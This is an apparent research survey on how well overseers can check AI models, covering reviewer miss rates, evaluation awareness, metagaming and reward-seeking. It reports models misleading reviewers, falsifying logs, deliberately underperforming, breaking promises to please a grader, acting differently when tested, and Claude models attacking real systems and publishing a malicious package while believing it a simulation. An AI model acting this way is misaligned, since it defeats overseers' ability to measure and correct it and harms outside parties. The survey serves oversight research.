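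Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and reviewers miss 20 of them. At best, training on their feedback removes the 80 errors they catch. The true error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, but the reviewers measure a rate of zero because they miss every remaining error. Rajput and colleagues derive the same floor, the initial error rate times the initial miss rate. They could not confirm it on real models because their training made the models worse, but the runs did show that a checker can greatly underestimate the error rate. In one run, the checker's measured rate stayed near 3 percent while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent.

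Training can also make errors more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with rewards that imitated human approval. Correctness barely improved, but on questions about long texts, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent under one reward. On programming tasks, where the reward was passing two simple tests, that share rose by 18 percentage points. The models learned to write faulty programs that passed the reviewers' own tests.

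The reviewers had only three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, so more careful reviewers might have missed fewer errors. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that had recognized deliberately planted deception almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these unintended errors.

More random checks by the same reviewers would not help, because they would miss the same errors. The overseer needs a method of checking that played no part in training. If such a method can detect all 200 errors in 10,000 answers, checking a random 2 percent of the answers finds at least one error with probability 98 percent. Further training on the results would gradually use up this advantage, as repeated answers use up a sketch's hidden random bits.

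Bowkis and colleagues add that AI errors may look unlike human ones, and that reviewers may have to work through far more research than before. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but in AI safety a mistake may become apparent only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

One reply is that people who expect hidden errors in AI-written research will discount it, so they would lose much of its value but would not become overconfident. That holds only if they discount it enough, which requires some idea of how many errors they miss.

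Another reply is that people can check much of this research without relying on their own judgment. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about work that experiments or formal methods can test, and proposes using it to help automate the more conceptual part. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers some evidence for the first step, reporting that AI agents found ways to reduce ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It cautions that the result may not extend to the hard-to-supervise research that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and that the measurements are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

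## Whether AI models can tell when and how they are checked

A model cannot know which of its answers an overseer will check if the overseer chooses them at random after the model has answered. But developers learn much of what they know about a model from staged tests, which may look different from real use. A model that notices the difference could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

To adapt to how it is checked, a model must be able to tell a test from real use, which is called evaluation awareness. It must also predict what the test rewards and change its behavior accordingly. The evidence that models can recognize tests is stronger than the evidence that they behave differently as a result.

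### Recognizing a test

In 2025 Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" and showed that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for the same distinction inside six openly available models. They used a linear probe, which is a simple formula for extracting information from the numbers a model computes while processing text (its activations).

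The probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording pointed to a real user or an evaluator. The average difference in activations within the pairs gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations point that way. Heidari and colleagues then compared real users' prompts with questions from a test of honesty.

The measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen real prompt as more like real use than a randomly chosen test question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models at the best layer (layers are the successive stages of a model's computation). At 0.7, the probe still ranks three pairs in ten wrongly.

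The real prompts and the test questions also differed in topic, style and length. The 16 pairs did not, so the probe is less likely to be detecting only style, but Heidari and colleagues cite a warning by Devbunova (2026) that prompt format can make such probes misleading. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 study of Llama-3.3-70B, used probes that classified existing tests for deception as test-like, so the tests meant to catch a model lying may be among the easiest to recognize. The problem will probably grow, since Chaudhary and colleagues found in 2025 that evaluation awareness increases with size among open models. Evaluation awareness also starts early in training. In the Olmo models, Heidari and colleagues' probe already worked on the base model, and it worked better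 after the first round of fine-tuning.

Another measure is how often a model writes, in its reasoning before answering, that it may be in a test, and this rate can be very low. Heidari and colleagues had another AI model score 3,000 responses from each of their six models, and at least 93.9 percent showed no sign of awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found almost no stated awareness in most open models, even in staged scenarios that gave them a chance to misbehave.

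A low rate of stated awareness is poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed it is being evaluated. Heidari and colleagues compared models' statements with a probe's readings prompt by prompt and found a correlation below 0.19 in all six models. In four of them, the probe predicted the model's statements no better than a random direction did. Outsiders may also see only a summary of a model's reasoning. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1 percent of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6 percent of the summaries.

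### Rates in newer models

Stated awareness is much more common in some recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results from two kinds of test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put Astra in six staged environments. OpenAI also had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had previously given to other models, while another AI model simulated the software tools.

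| Model | Setting | Share of samples with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

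A model that suspected a test everywhere would score highly on this measure even if it could not recognize tests, so the rate in real use matters too. Astra mentioned a test in the simulated tasks almost 13 times as often as the models that had done the original work. Part of this difference may be due to the models rather than the tasks, since Astra did not do the original work. OpenAI puts more weight on another comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to pick the real record from a pair. It chose Astra's simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, and 50 percent would mean that it could not tell the two apart.

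The difference between Apollo's tests and the simulated tasks suggests that tests built from real work are harder to recognize than invented scenarios. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only a few days for testing.

Suppose a model behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, and otherwise behaved as it does in real use. At Astra's rate of 50.6 percent, the rate of misbehaviour measured in Apollo's tests would be about half the true rate. An overseer could correct for that, but not if the model also recognized tests without mentioning them, because nobody would know what share of the results to discard.

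Anthropic's models show a similar trend. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Reasoning about the grader

A model can reason about what will earn a high score without deciding whether it is in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a study published on OpenAI's alignment research blog. The name comes from players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose a move within it. The term covers all reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given.

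One study examined part of the training of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, before the model had any safety training. In this phase, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for solving tasks. None of the training environments concerned alignment, yet the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. In capability tests this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test.

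Metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Incentives mattered more. In one test, mentions of evaluation rose during training when Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, but not when they told it that scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment.

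As metagaming increased, the rate of misaligned actions in several alignment tests stayed about the same or rose. A model can also misjudge what a test rewards. For instance, it can recognize a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions but conclude that the test rewards obedience.

Later alignment training had mixed effects, as the table shows for three tests.

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
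|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low to avoid restrictions | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% to 58.3% | not given |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the log test's apparent success meant that the model had started to act well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

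In real use, metagaming was rare, confirmed in about 1 in 10,000 conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 3 in 10,000 ChatGPT responses. In the confirmed cases, the models reasoned about graders without showing any awareness that they were in real use. Both rates count only reasoning that the models wrote down. The rates are not comparable with each other because they come from different models, and one counts conversations while the other counts responses.

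### Siding with the grader

A model that reasons about its grader may or may not act on what it thinks the grader rewards. Normally one cannot tell which, because a grader usually rewards what the developer intends, so a model that pursues the reward behaves the same as one that pursues the developer's intention. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by giving models false beliefs about what their grader rewards.

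They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Let R₁ be how often the first copy writes in a given style when the grader supposedly prefers it, and R₂ how often the second copy writes in that style when users supposedly prefer it. If

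R₁ - R₂

is positive, the model sides with the grader.

The training documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. They taught models the preferences through training rather than stating them in prompts, because a capable model might recognize a grader's preference in a prompt as a test and respond to the test instead. To check the method, they applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the party each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

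They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at successive stages of the same training phase, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. The trend was not uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

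The clearest result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who value honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value completing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
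|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it had read any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewards completion therefore had little effect, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

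These experiments measure how strongly a model acts on a belief about the grader when the documents supply that belief. They do not show that a model can work out by itself what a real overseer will reward. They also used versions of an older model that had no safety training, so the 78-point difference is not an estimate for current products.

Newer models do track their graders, though. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments where cheating is easier from those where it is harder. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

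### How much awareness changes behaviour

The most direct test is to change a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study named after people's tendency to behave differently when observed, adjusted activations in open models to raise or lower this awareness. According to the study, a model that detects a test may try harder to pass it, but it may also comply more readily with a harmful request because the consequences do not seem real.

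*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. One would expect this result if the model had been behaving well partly because it recognized the test.

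Another explanation is that suppressing the neurons involved in evaluation awareness may reduce refusals directly, regardless of evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that these neurons also contribute to refusing requests. When the experimenters preserved the part responsible for refusal, stated awareness remained low but some of the lost refusals came back. Earlier experiments of this kind may therefore have overestimated the effect of awareness on refusals.

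A model's behavior can also depend on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separated responses in which Qwen3-32B suspected a test of its ability from those in which it suspected a test of its limits. According to the abstract, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of ability.

The suspicion itself seems to cause only a small part of this gap. Responses that kept a sentence about a safety test ended in refusal 3.94 percentage points more often than responses in which the experimenters had cut the sentence off. For a sentence about a test of ability, the difference was 0.77 percentage points, which could be due to chance. According to the paper, even these differences should not be read as causal, because the responses compared may have differed in other ways.

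A model's awareness that it is being tested can also affect its behaviour without appearing in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a harmless coding convention, more often in tests than in real use. They then replaced every passage of reasoning in which they detected a mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. The experiment shows that this trained difference can persist when the reasoning does not mention a test, but not how often such a difference arises without that training.

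Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much awareness of being evaluated affects a model's behaviour: Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* and Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. Both can be right, since the effect may depend on the model and on how plausible the test is.

In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, monitors raised 53 percent fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's stated awareness of being tested does not explain this difference. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 percent, but it should have shrunk if those tasks were the reason for Astra's lead. This comparison cannot rule out an effect of awareness that Astra never stated.

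### Mistaking real systems for a test

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant must find secret information on a target machine. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

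In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real by showing other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies classified 79 percent of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described what it saw as real in only 1 percent of its steps.

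Anthropic then reran the model from selected points with altered evidence. When stronger signs of a real network were added just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which its output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead with publishing in about 45 percent of runs either way. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs.

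The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents happened because the models believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27 percent when promised that the operators would not read the reply. Anthropic thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and found weak evidence in the model's activations of doubts that it did not express.

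These incidents show that an overseer cannot assume a model will behave well when it suspects a test. If the test appears to be about hacking skill, the suspicion can remove a reason for restraint. The incidents do not show that models often mistake real use for a test unprompted, since the instructions had told these models they were in one.

The same ambiguity affects tests designed to prevent a repetition. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 after the ban on internet access was made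 more explicit. The institute could not yet say how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had influenced its actions.

### Aimed or random errors

If a model's errors were random, an overseer would face something closer to Shannon's noise than to an adversary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

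Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half averages 10, so all of its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

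Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests. In all of them, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but equally or less coherent errors on hard tasks. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

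Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025, and agents now work on much longer tasks. In the break-ins that Anthropic assessed, the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 kept misreading the evidence in ways that let it continue. The finding about longer reasoning might suggest that agents' errors are more random today, but these runs are a counterexample.

More basically, incoherence does not distinguish accidents from deception. Suppose a model deliberately lies in a random tenth of its answers to the same yes-or-no question. Count a true answer as 0 and a lie as 1. The average is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09, and the incoherence is 0.9. The measure therefore counts 90 percent of the error from deliberate lies as incoherent. An honest model that has learned one wrong fact and always repeats it has an incoherence of 0.

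Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a clearly defined correct result, so it can reveal little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. It is more useful for deciding how to check models. Averaging several answers from the same model removes variance, as they confirmed, but not bias. A vote among different models can also fail to remove errors they share, such as those Kim and colleagues found.

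### Which adversary model fits current systems

In staged tests, current models resemble the myopic adversary, which sees the codeword through noise, because they pick up imperfect clues about whether they are being tested. It would be too optimistic to treat them as oblivious, despite the low rates of stated awareness in older models. Assuming omniscience would be too pessimistic, since even Astra at maximum effort mentioned a test in only about half of Apollo's samples, and models sometimes misread both their surroundings and what a test rewards.

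One weakness of the comparison is that noise in the coding model affects each bit independently, while tests of the same kind share the same giveaways. An AI model that recognizes one such test will probably recognize most of the others. Running a thousand more of them makes the measured rate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use. An overseer gains more from varied tests, especially ones built from real tasks.

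The oblivious adversary model still fits when checks are drawn at random from finished answers, because skill at recognizing contrived scenarios does not help an AI model predict which answers will be checked. The AI model can still learn which kinds of error reviewers reward or overlook, and the experiments on o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can make models more likely to act on such knowledge.

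Random sampling will usually miss a single decisive act of sabotage, so developers also need tests that stage an opportunity for one. These tests are the hardest to make plausible, and evaluation awareness weakens their evidence the most.
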